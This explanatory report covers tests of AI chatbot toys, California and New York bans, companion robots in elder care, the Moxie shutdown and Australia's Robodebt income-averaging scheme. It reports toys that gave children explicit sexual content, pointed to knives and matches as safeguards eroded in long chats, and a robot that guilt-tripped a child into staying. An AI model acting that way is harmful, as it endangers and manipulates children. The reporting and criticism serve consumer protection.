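A toy's maker can write stricter instructions for the model or add a filter that checks each reply before the child hears it. The model's supplier can set rules for toymakers and withdraw access from those who break them. Parents can choose settings beforehand and sometimes read a transcript afterwards. Only software can intervene in the second or two between the child's question and the toy's answer, so without a good filter, the reply reaches the child with no effective check.

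Model suppliers have left much of the job of keeping children safe to toymakers. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that no one under 13 may use its models, yet it let companies build them into toys for much younger children. Its policies require those companies to keep minors safe, and it offers them tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers have to use these tools.

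### The product tests

Murray and colleagues at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four toys for their 2025 tests, but one couldn't hold an internet connection. The other three were Grok, a plush rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's model; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. The researchers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked the toys about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence, both in brief exchanges and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

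In brief exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex or refer the user to an adult. Kumma's responses became much worse in long exchanges. After a researcher used a single sexual term, the bear explained it in detail and asked what the user would like to try. In other conversations, it brought up explicit topics that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

All seven toys that PIRG tested in 2026 gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*, and two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* gives results for individual toys. The table combines the two years.

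| Toy and year of test | Dangerous objects it helped to locate | Sexual topics in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2025 | Plastic bags | Kept clear limits |
| Miko 3, 2025 | Plastic bags, matches | Could not hold a long conversation |
| Kumma, 2025 | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Explicit, and raised new topics itself |
| GoLabs AI Panda, 2026 | Knives, in a list of ten places | Explicit |
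| Alilo Smart AI Bunny, 2026 | Several household objects | Explicit |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti, 2026 | Several household objects | Safeguards mostly held |
| Ropet Kamomo, 2026 | Some information | Not explicit |

The Kamomo had a different fault, which was that its camera took pictures unexpectedly even in the mode meant for minors.

In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, R.J. Cross of PIRG explains that the Panda and the Bunny began by treating the user as a child but later lost that context. The Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the Panda's after 30 to 40. This is probably because a language model composes each reply from all the text it has received, and the maker's instructions become a smaller share of that text as the conversation grows. If the instructions are 200 words long and the conversation adds 100 words a minute, they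 make up 200 of 3,200 words, or about 6%, after half an hour. This percentage doesn't measure the instructions' influence, because developers train models to give them extra weight, but it does show how much other text can also affect the reply.

Miko 3 avoided the problem in 2025 because it did not retain what it was told. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked what it was, the robot could not answer. This made it a duller companion but left little room for a conversation to drift. The Panda could resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A small child could therefore pick it up after an older sibling had weakened them over an hour of conversation.

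Publicity got some of the toys fixed. A day after PIRG's 2025 report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when the bear went back on sale, PIRG found it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. OpenAI could have acted earlier but did so only after a consumer group had tested the toys. The Alilo Bunny failed in much the same way two years in a row. After the 2026 tests, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the flagged toys.

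Common Sense Media, which advises families on technology, ran separate tests. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 in January and rated the overall risk of AI toys unacceptable. The test accounts were set to ages 6 to 13, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), so the test didn't directly measure how the toys behave on settings for younger children. In November, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published tests of five Wi-Fi-connected toys. ConsumerAffairs reports that these toys could give age-inappropriate responses and interact in ways that might undermine a child's relationships with family and friends. Common Sense Media advises parents to avoid AI companion toys for children aged five and under, and to be careful with them up to age 12.

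These tests don't show how often a child hears such things in ordinary play. Adults ran the tests and deliberately probed the toys' limits, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys also answered the same question differently on different occasions.

If a toy gets through 60 independent test conversations without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, a child who had one conversation a day would meet a failure more than once a month on average. This limit also assumes that the test conversations resemble the child's, which they may not. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as that of a shooting game and started talking about the game, without any hostile prompting.

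### How easily children are influenced

Advocates such as Rachel Franz of the children's group Fairplay argue that young children are especially likely to trust a toy that presents itself as a friend (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). Franz adds that such toys can displace time with people. These are expert opinions. Experimental evidence is more limited, and the best-known study predates toys with language models.

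In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length. The answer was easy to see, but a group of small humanoid robots sometimes agreed on a wrong one. Adults went along with a group of people who did this but not with the robots, while children aged seven to nine did follow the robots. The children answered 87% of the questions correctly when alone and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer.

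It is hard to say how far this applies to a talking bear. The children were older than many of the toys' users, and they faced a unanimous group. When Solomon Asch ran the original task with adults in the 1950s, a single person giving wrong answers had almost no effect. But the children could see the lines for themselves. A four-year-old who asks a bear whether a battery is safe to lick has no such evidence, and may believe the answer without any social pressure.

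For *AI in the Early Years* (2026), Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and colleagues at Cambridge observed something closer to ordinary play, watching 14 young children with Gabbo, another of Curio's soft toys. Some of the children showed it affection, but the toy often misunderstood them and was poor at pretend play. When one child said he was sad, Gabbo replied cheerfully and changed the subject. The study was small, and its short sessions can't show the effects of months of play, but it suggests that a toy is more likely to misunderstand an ordinary child than to talk to them about sex.

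An AI toy's poor pretend play matters if the child would otherwise have invented the game. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) proposes, as a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and argues that AI toys often break this rule. Nobody yet has long-term data on children who grow up with these toys.

Some of the toys also made it harder to stop playing. When a PIRG researcher asked Miko 3 whether he could go, it showed a frightened face and suggested another activity. It also said it would feel very sad if the user left. A four-year-old may feel responsible for the robot's feelings. According to KERO, the maker had removed this behaviour by 2026, so it was evidently a design choice.

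### What parents can see and stop

KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids* quotes Curio as saying that parents are "always in the driver's seat". Parents have the authority, since they buy the toy and can take it away. To use that authority well, they need to know what the toy is saying and be able to stop it in time. Murray and colleagues found large differences between the three toys they tested in 2025.

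| Toy | What a parent could see | What a parent could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Full transcripts, produced in real time | The toy's character, through a written prompt, but not its hours of use |
| Miko 3 | Summaries of activity and time, but no conversations | Up to 15 words or phrases; time limits did not affect the robot |
| Kumma | Nothing | No working limits on conversation or time |

Grok's transcripts were reasonably accurate and offered the best oversight of the three. A parent who read them as they appeared would be on the loop, but none of the toys let parents switch them off remotely, so a father at work who saw the conversation going wrong would have to telephone someone at home. He would also need to be reading at the right moment, because none of the toys sent alerts about worrying topics. If he waited until evening, an hour of talk at 100 words a minute would give him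 6,000 words to read, which would take about half an hour every day.

Parents who see an incomplete usage record may be less likely to check on their child than parents who have no record. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. Miko also sold a subscription that included time limits, but when the researchers set a 30-minute limit, the robot kept running because the limits applied only to part of the phone app.

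Even a full transcript may differ from what the child said, because speech software produces it. Curio says that it deletes the audio promptly after transcription. This protects the child's privacy but prevents a parent who finds a strange exchange from checking whether the child really said it. The text also won't show whether the child was laughing or upset, or which child was speaking. Parents seem to expect some of these difficulties. *How parents view AI-enabled toys for young children*, an SSRS survey of 1,004 American parents of children up to age eight, found that more than eight in ten were concerned about the collection of their child's personal information. In Common Sense Media's poll, 79% worried about setting limits on use.

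Miko has since added a more useful control, a switch that turns off the chatbot but keeps the stored games and stories. It works without the parent having to watch, read or react. But it can only allow or block conversation entirely, and parents who don't know about the problem have no reason to use it.

### The California and New York bans

American law requires independent testing of toys for hazards such as lead, but the federal product safety regulator had issued no formal guidance on AI toys by early 2026, according to Mondaq. Two states have since decided to keep many of these toys off the market temporarily.

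California was the first state to act. State senator Steve Padilla's bill originally proposed a four-year moratorium on making and selling chatbot toys for anyone under 18, as HotHardware reported in *Will California Become The First State To Ban AI Toys For Kids?* The moratorium became law in September 2026. According to a toynews-online.biz blog post, *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), it starts on 1 January and pauses sales of these toys for children under 16.

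On 24 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's five-year ban on chatbot toys, which takes effect on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas season. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with an AI companion embedded in or integrated with it. It uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products for children aged 12 and under. No one may make, exchange, distribute or sell a chatbot toy in the state, or hold one for sale. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day per violation, without proving that anyone was injured.

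The definition of an AI companion comes from New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots. ConsumerAffairs explains that it covers software designed to mimic an ongoing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. A doll that plays recorded phrases is therefore legal. A toy with a language model but no memory might be legal too, but it could still be unsafe. Miko 3 had almost no memory in 2025, and it told a supposed five-year-old where to find matches. If makers remove memory to escape the ban, they will at least remove one cause of safeguard failures.

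Enforcement is also uncertain. The ban applies to everyone, but the attorney general's powers under the act apply only to an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. A court may have to decide whether that includes an ordinary shop. FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* also reported that it was unclear whether the state would inspect shops.

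The Toy Association, which represents about 850 manufacturers, opposes moratoriums. It wants researchers to study the toys' safety and has written guidelines for companies that make them. Critics of the California bill added that a ban could deprive children of useful tutors and language-learning tools. A study cited by Murray and colleagues gives this some support, as a chatbot improved results in primary-school English classes for speakers of other languages. But that is evidence for a teaching program, and a toy can teach vocabulary without being presented as the child's best friend.

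Supporters of the bans reply that the toys should be studied before they are sold. Padilla said that children should not be "lab rats for Big Tech to experiment on", and the New York bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, described its pause as time for experts to study the effects and design protections. In Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026), consumer advocates call on more states to follow. The supporters' argument is strongest for children under five, who can't judge the toys' answers and whose parents can't listen all day, and weaker for a twelve-year-old, who may well have access to a chatbot on a phone, which neither ban covers.

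However, New York's act doesn't order the study that its sponsor promised. The State Senate's first printed version of the bill had a section on an interagency study, but the amended version left it out. The Senate's press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, still describes a task force that would study the risks during the ban. The act also has no exemption for research, so a company that supplied toys for a university trial in New York might violate the ban on distribution. Unless researchers elsewhere study the risks, legislators could have little more evidence when the ban expires in 2032 than they had when they passed it.

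## Companion robots for older people and children

Paro is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. Care homes use it mainly to comfort people with dementia. It makes only seal noises, so it can't give bad advice as the talking toys can. Software processes the signals from its five sensors and moves its flippers, tail and eyes in response. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a systematic review of such devices, reports that Paro also has a basic model of emotions, which it uses to display happiness, anger or sleepiness, and that it can learn to respond to a name.

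### The trial with a switched-off seal

A resident who is given Paro, a robotic seal, also gets a soft object to hold and a visit from whoever brings it, so it is hard to tell whether the robot's behaviour helps. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested this with 415 residents of 28 care homes in Queensland, all aged 60 or over and diagnosed with dementia. They randomised whole homes so that residents would not come across another group's seal. In nine homes, 138 residents had Paro for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In another ten, 140 residents had the same seal on the same schedule, but with its robotic features disabled. The remaining 137 residents received their usual care.

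Research assistants handed over the seal with a set introduction, then let the resident use it as they liked. The team measured engagement, mood and agitation from video, and care staff filled in a questionnaire about agitation. The table gives the main results after ten weeks, in standard deviations. Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as a small effect and 0.6 as a medium one.

| Outcome | Paro against switched-off seal | Paro against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
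|---|---|---|---|
| More looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| More positive speech | 0.29 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| More pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 | No clear difference |
| Less time with a neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on video | No clear difference | 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

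The working Paro seal held people's attention better than the switched-off one, but it had no clear advantage in mood or agitation. That doesn't prove the two were equally good. Only the working seal produced more pleasure than usual care, with the switched-off seal somewhere in between. Novelty also played a part. In a separate week-by-week analysis, the working seal's lead over usual care in pleasure fell from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.35 in week 10, and it beat the switched-off seal on pleasure only in week 1.

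The results with the switched-off seal therefore suggest that some of the comfort comes from the soft, heavy object or from the visit, and that the motors and sensors mostly add interest. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy can work well where resources are limited, which is useful advice because a Paro costs several thousand dollars. They also found more anger in both seal groups in the early weeks and attributed this to a few residents. Some were angry because the seal had interrupted them, others because someone had taken it away.

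Later research hasn't changed this picture much. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis of 13 studies, which found that companion robots affected agitation but not depression or quality of life. The residents staff worry about most may benefit least. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more from Paro.

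*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* compared one and three weekly sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, among 85 people in six group homes. After a month, caregivers reported less burden in the homes with three sessions, but the difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. The trial had no group without Paro, and the caregivers presumably knew how many sessions their home received.

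### ElliQ and the figures on loneliness

Unlike Paro, which responds to touch and speech, ElliQ starts conversations. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ for older people who live alone. The Indian Express article *To stay in her home, she let in an AI robot* describes a device that looks like a small reading lamp, on a stand with a tablet and a camera. Every few hours, it offers a joke, a game, a breathing exercise or conversation. The company has shipped a few thousand units since 2023, mostly through charities and state health departments.

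One ElliQ companion robot went to Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington state who sometimes went several days without seeing anyone. In the first days she turned down the games and jokes it offered. ElliQ had taken over the first step of the decision, proposing an activity, but she could still accept or refuse it. Saying no several times a day takes some effort, though, and a person with dementia may not be able to do it.

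The best-known figure on ElliQ's benefits comes from New York State's Office for the Aging, which gave the robot to several hundred people and in 2023 announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. The figure appears to be the share of users who said the robot helped, not a measured fall in loneliness, and there was no comparison group. People who give up on a robot also tend to drop out of such surveys. If 30 of 100 people returned it and 95% of the other 70 said it helped, only about two-thirds of the original 100 would have reported a benefit.

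The state agency was promoting its own programme, so its figure is hardly more independent than the company's. The company's chief executive also co-wrote a 2024 research journal article on ElliQ with Elizabeth Broadbent and colleagues. Independent evidence on loneliness is better for Paro, where *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* cites two studies that found an improvement, but those findings can't be assumed to apply to ElliQ, a talking device that resembles a lamp.

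### Barcelona's robots and the people behind them

Barcelona is putting robots into the homes of people in the early stages of cognitive decline as an extension of its telecare service. According to Flash's *Όταν η τεχνολογία… πιάνει ρυθμό*, a €3.8 million grant from the EU's Covid recovery funds supports the 600-robot programme. The first reports, in March 2026, described all 600 as deployed. In November, Noticia's *В 250 барселонских квартирах уже поселились роботы-компаньоны* reported that the city had bought 600 and that 250 flats had one so far.

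Irene Veglison, 67, has a robot that reminds her to take her medicine at nine, tells her about doctor's appointments and plays music. She danced with it, which she hadn't done for years. In an emergency she can call a social worker through the robot, and staff can turn on its camera remotely to see what has happened. She told reporters that many people are "hidden" behind the machine, looking after her and checking whether she has fallen.

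This is better than a robot on its own, because the staff can send help. But Veglison may have been relying on a function her robot didn't yet have. In the same article, the councillor in charge, Marta Villanueva Cendán, said the city wanted the robots to detect falls and alert staff in future. Until they could, a woman who had fallen and couldn't reach the robot or call out would get no help from the camera, because nobody would know to turn it on. Noticia lists fall detection among the robots' functions by November. Users need to know which version they have, and so do relatives who might telephone less often because they believe someone is watching.

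### Deception, human contact and control

Amanda and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield made the best-known objections to robots like these. In "Granny and the Robots" (2012), they weighed the possible benefits of robot care for older people against risks including deception, less human contact and a loss of control.

The argument about deception dates to 2002, when the philosopher Robert Sparrow claimed that people benefit substantially from a robot pet only if they mistake it for something that cares about them, and that it is wrong to design products that depend on this mistake. Sherry Turkle of MIT makes a similar point in TRT World's *When a robot dies, are you sad?*, saying that "simulated love is never love."

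However, people can benefit without a false belief. When a firefighter called the robot "her", Worrell corrected him: "It. Not her." People enjoy novels and puppets without being deceived, and there is no obvious reason why an adult who knows what a robot is can't enjoy its company. The switched-off seal also supports this reply, because it displayed no emotions and still seemed to help a little. That support is limited because the residents in Queensland had severe impairments, with average scores of about 7 out of 30 on a cognitive test, and the trial didn't establish whether they took either seal for a living animal. The ELIZA effect also shows that knowing the truth doesn't fully protect people.

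Deception seems much worse when someone uses it for gain. A resident who strokes a robot seal believing it is alive loses very little, but if a robot tells a lonely man that it will miss him if his subscription lapses, the company makes money from his mistaken belief. Care staff can avoid adding to the deception by not calling the seal a real animal and by answering honestly when a resident asks.

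Whether robots reduce human contact depends mostly on what managers do with the staff time that robots save. If a home with 40 residents gives each of them three 15-minute robot sessions a week, and a carer would otherwise have sat with them, the robot saves as much as 30 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. The manager can use those hours for conversation and walks or cut the job, and a trial of the robot can't show which will happen. Moyle and colleagues say that Paro should not replace staff time. In Spain, Castilla-La Mancha announced a trial of two robots in an Albacete care home. Cruz (2026), in *Los robots irrumpen en las residencias*, reports that critics call the idea absurd in a system that needs more carers.

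Defenders of companion robots usually reply that many people would otherwise have nobody. Nearly two million people over 65 live alone in Spain, and Flash cites estimates that the country will have to double its long-term care workforce by 2030. Worrell's nearest relative lived more than 100 miles away, so her realistic alternative to ElliQ was being alone.

This is a strong reply for an individual but a weaker one for a government, which could fund something else instead. If Barcelona's grant covered the whole cost, each robot cost about €6,300. At €20 an hour, that would pay for roughly 315 hours with a visitor, or a little over an hour a week for five years, which many people might prefer. But care workers in Spain earn about €10,000 a year less than the national average, and the city may not find enough of them at that rate. A robot can also give reminders every day, which a weekly visitor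 can't.

Robots can increase or reduce a person's control over their life. Worrell told her doctor that staying in her house was one of her last goals. If ElliQ helps her do that, she gains control over something that matters far more to her than whether the robot tells an unwanted joke. But she may lose control over her life at home if her family or a care agency decides when the robot speaks and who can use the camera.

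### Decisions for a person with dementia

Consent is agreement by someone who understands what they are agreeing to, while assent is a willingness to go along with something, with or without full understanding. In Queensland, residents who could give written consent did so, and next of kin consented for the others. The researchers then asked every resident in the two seal groups for verbal assent at each session, so a resident could decline a session even if a relative had consented for them.

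That is a good model for ordinary care too. The ability to decide also varies with the decision, so a man who can't manage his money may still be able to say whether he wants a robot in his bedroom. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, requires others to help a person decide before they conclude that he can't. Anyone who then decides for him must act in his best interests and consider his past and present wishes.

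A person's past and present wishes can conflict. Suppose a retired professor once told her son that she would find a robot pet humiliating. She now has severe dementia, and she smiles and talks when a nurse puts Paro on her lap. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people's earlier values should govern their care after they lose the capacity to form new ones. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that care should serve the person who exists now, whose interests may have changed.

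For the seal, Dresser's view seems right. The professor's pleasure is real, the session lasts 15 minutes, and the nurse can stop at any time. A camera is different because the professor may not notice it and so can't object. Her smile is no evidence that she would accept strangers looking into her bedroom, and her earlier views on privacy are the best guide available. People in the early stages of decline, like Barcelona's users, can still say what they would want later, and the best time to ask them is when the robot arrives.

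The power to decide could then be divided as follows.

| Decision | Who decides if the person can't consent | What happens if the person objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in the robot | A legally authorised proxy, guided by the person's wishes | Staff take it away and may offer it another day |
| Starting a session or conversation | The person, through assent | It ends at once |
| Turning on the camera | Trained staff, under emergency rules that the proxy has approved | Staff turn it off unless someone is in immediate danger |
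| Keeping the robot long term | The proxy, after a regular review with staff | The review takes place early |

People need to be able to use their right to switch the robot off. A button is no use to someone who can't reach or recognise it, so turning away or pushing the robot aside should count as a refusal. Others can reach the button but may not want to press it. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that participants associated even an industrial robot's movement at switch-off with death. The researchers interviewed them immediately afterwards, so the feeling may fade, but a designer could still make the robot appear to go to sleep. Switching off a robot seal is safe, but switching off a robot that detects falls may not be. The conversation and the alarm should have separate switches, so that someone who is tired of being talked to can keep the alarm.

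### The Moxie shutdown

None of these arrangements helps if the manufacturer switches off the robot. In 2020, the American company Embodied released Moxie, a small blue robot with an animated face, for children aged five to ten. It cost $799. Embodied designed it to teach social and emotional skills, and some of its users were autistic children.

Like the newer talking toys, Moxie could hold a conversation only while connected to remote servers, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Many parents may not have realised how much the robot depended on this connection. At the launch, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of the processing took place on the robot. That figure is reassuring about privacy but is a poor guide to how much the robot depends on the servers, because it can't hold a conversation offline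 if the remaining 10% includes composing the replies.

In early December 2024, an investor withdrew from a funding round and Embodied announced that it was closing. The company's *Closing FAQs* told families that Moxie would probably stop working within days. Embodied offered no refunds, but said it would try to prioritise purchases from the last 30 days if it sold its assets. Parents still paying off a loan for the robot had to contact the lender. The company also pointed out that its terms of service let it end the service without notice. It supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

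Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye, but these don't show how many children were that upset. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, found just 11 different videos about the shutdown, although most families presumably didn't film their children's reactions. Attachment could also vary within a family. Inc. Russia describes a ten-year-old in New York who went to Moxie when he wanted to talk, while his older brother found its delays annoying and had trouble making it understand him.

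Embodied had also told families that no local program could replace its cloud services. About two weeks later, it announced a plan for a partial local replacement. AppleInsider's *moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* explains that this program, OpenMoxie, would run on a computer in the family's home and take over the robot's basic functions. Embodied's earlier answer may have been true of the complete product, but parents who had already told their children that Moxie was dying now had to decide whether to take back what they had said.

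According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, families had to install an update on their Moxie robot and then set up the OpenMoxie program themselves. Without both, the robot would stop working when the company shut down its servers, by 30 January 2025. There was no customer support, so the company referred people to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. Parents gained authority over the robot, but many were unable to exercise that authority. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the company's messages and users' online reactions, and concluded that the shutdown had shifted the emotional and technical burdens to parents.

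A new company, Moxie Robots, bought the rights in 2025 and offered to reactivate existing robots for $39 a month. The company had received none of Embodied's data, so a reactivated robot would have no record of the child. Inc. Russia reports that Moxie Robots later closed too and advised customers to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie.

### What a maker owes its users

A company that shuts down a companion robot should at least give reasonable notice. Families need time to explain the shutdown and choose when to say goodbye, and there is some evidence that the choice matters. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities around AI companions, found more closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves. Users who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix it. Moxie's two revivals may have been hard on some children for the same reason,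 but the study was about chatbots, so it can't confirm this.

A bankrupt company has no money to keep its robots running through a notice period. Popular Science reports that consumer groups had already asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to address products that stop working without the maker's software. They wanted companies to guarantee a minimum period of support and to keep the main functions working offline. A company could meet the first demand by setting money aside at each sale. If a robot cost $10 a month to run, a six-month notice period would cost $60, or 7.5% of Moxie's price. A third party would have to hold the money so that creditors couldn't take it.

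Releasing the software is cheaper but only works with preparation. OpenMoxie existed because people at a failing company wrote it in a hurry. A maker could instead deposit a tested local version with a third party before selling the first robot. This version might offer only stories and games, but it should keep the limits on what the robot can say to a child. Somebody also has to fix security faults after the release, and a volunteer community can't promise to do that.

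Public opinion offers little guidance on how far these duties should go. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible. They most often named the company, but also blamed parents, developers and the government. Even after watching the video, participants were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have to continue. Opponents cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence.

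The first argument is stronger against a duty to run servers forever, which would probably keep small companies out of the market. It is weak against requiring a fixed period of notice and a local version, because buyers can pay for both in the price. The second argument is a reason to help a child let go of the robot gradually, but it doesn't justify cutting the child off within days.

Data needs similar planning. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* pointed out that parents who withdrew consent to data collection would make the robot inoperable. When Embodied shut down, it promised to delete personal data but also told families that a buyer of the company would receive it. Giving parents a copy of the data would solve both problems, since they could load it into a local version or destroy it.

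A person with dementia may forget even a good notice and ask for the robot again the next morning. A care home that expects residents to become attached to a robot should therefore ask, before buying it, whether it will work without its maker's support. Paro needs no company server, so existing seals would keep working until their parts wore out. The residents in Queensland also seemed to get some comfort from a seal that didn't move.

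## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and Arkansas

People who live on a government benefit cannot opt out of the system that assesses them, as parents could decide not to buy a Moxie. Australia's Robodebt scheme and a home-care formula in the US state of Arkansas both took a trained official out of the decision and left the task of finding mistakes to people with little money or strength.

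### Income averaging

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, searched for past overpayments. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints a later Royal Commission's account of the method. The tax office gave the Department of Human Services the income that employers had reported for each recipient, and a program compared it with what the recipient had declared. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the employment period. If the average was too high for a full benefit, the program registered an overpayment for each fortnight on benefit, and the department began recovering it.

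Take a single woman without children who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the 2016–17 financial year. She then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit at the time. She correctly declared that she earned nothing in those fortnights. Her employer reported A$26,000 and gave the whole year as the employment period, so the program assigned her

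26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

Under the income test of that year, a recipient could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 reduced it by 60 cents. At A$1,000 the reduction is

0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60.

The full payment was about A$530, so on the program's figures she was entitled to almost nothing.

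| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | Full payment |
| Overpayment under the law | None | None |
| Overpayment after averaging | None | A$522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$6,793.80. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring it to A$7,473.18.

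If the employer had entered the date she left, the program would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers only had to report the financial year, so her debt depended on whether her employer had chosen to give the exact date. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. People who move on and off benefits often have casual or seasonal work, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it targeted.

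### The burden of proof

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. For each one, they read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, used their legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week under Robodebt, roughly fifty times the old rate. It could do this because it no longer investigated each case before demanding an explanation.

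Recipients now had to do work that officers had done, but they didn't have the officers' powers. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some recipients were ashamed to tell a former employer that they had been on benefits. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, where the system sometimes crashed or deleted income they had already declared.

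This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the human with the time-limited veto was the recipient, who might not have known about it. Letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total because it was true, without being warned that the program would average it. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures in the Tasmanian Times, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so recipients were responsible for correcting an error they couldn't see.

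### Four years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. The proposal left out averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

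Once the scheme was running, several institutions had the power to check it. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, cancelled some debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn from them. (A count of successful appeals wouldn't have given the scheme's error rate either, because people who appeal are not a representative sample.)

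In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. The Department of Social Services had given him misleading explanations, and ministers then used his report to answer critics. In August 2018, outside lawyers sent the department draft advice that the law did not permit averaging, but nobody finalised or acted on it. Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019, and the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told it that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady fortnightly earnings over exactly the same period. The government then announced, on 19 November 2019, that it would stop raising debts on tax data alone.

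The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), some victims went without food and some took their own lives. The software had faults, such as counting some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, but it was only partly to blame, because people who knew of the legal problem kept using it.

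### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government agreed to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. According to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, recipients had also brought a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice pursued for more than A$14,000.

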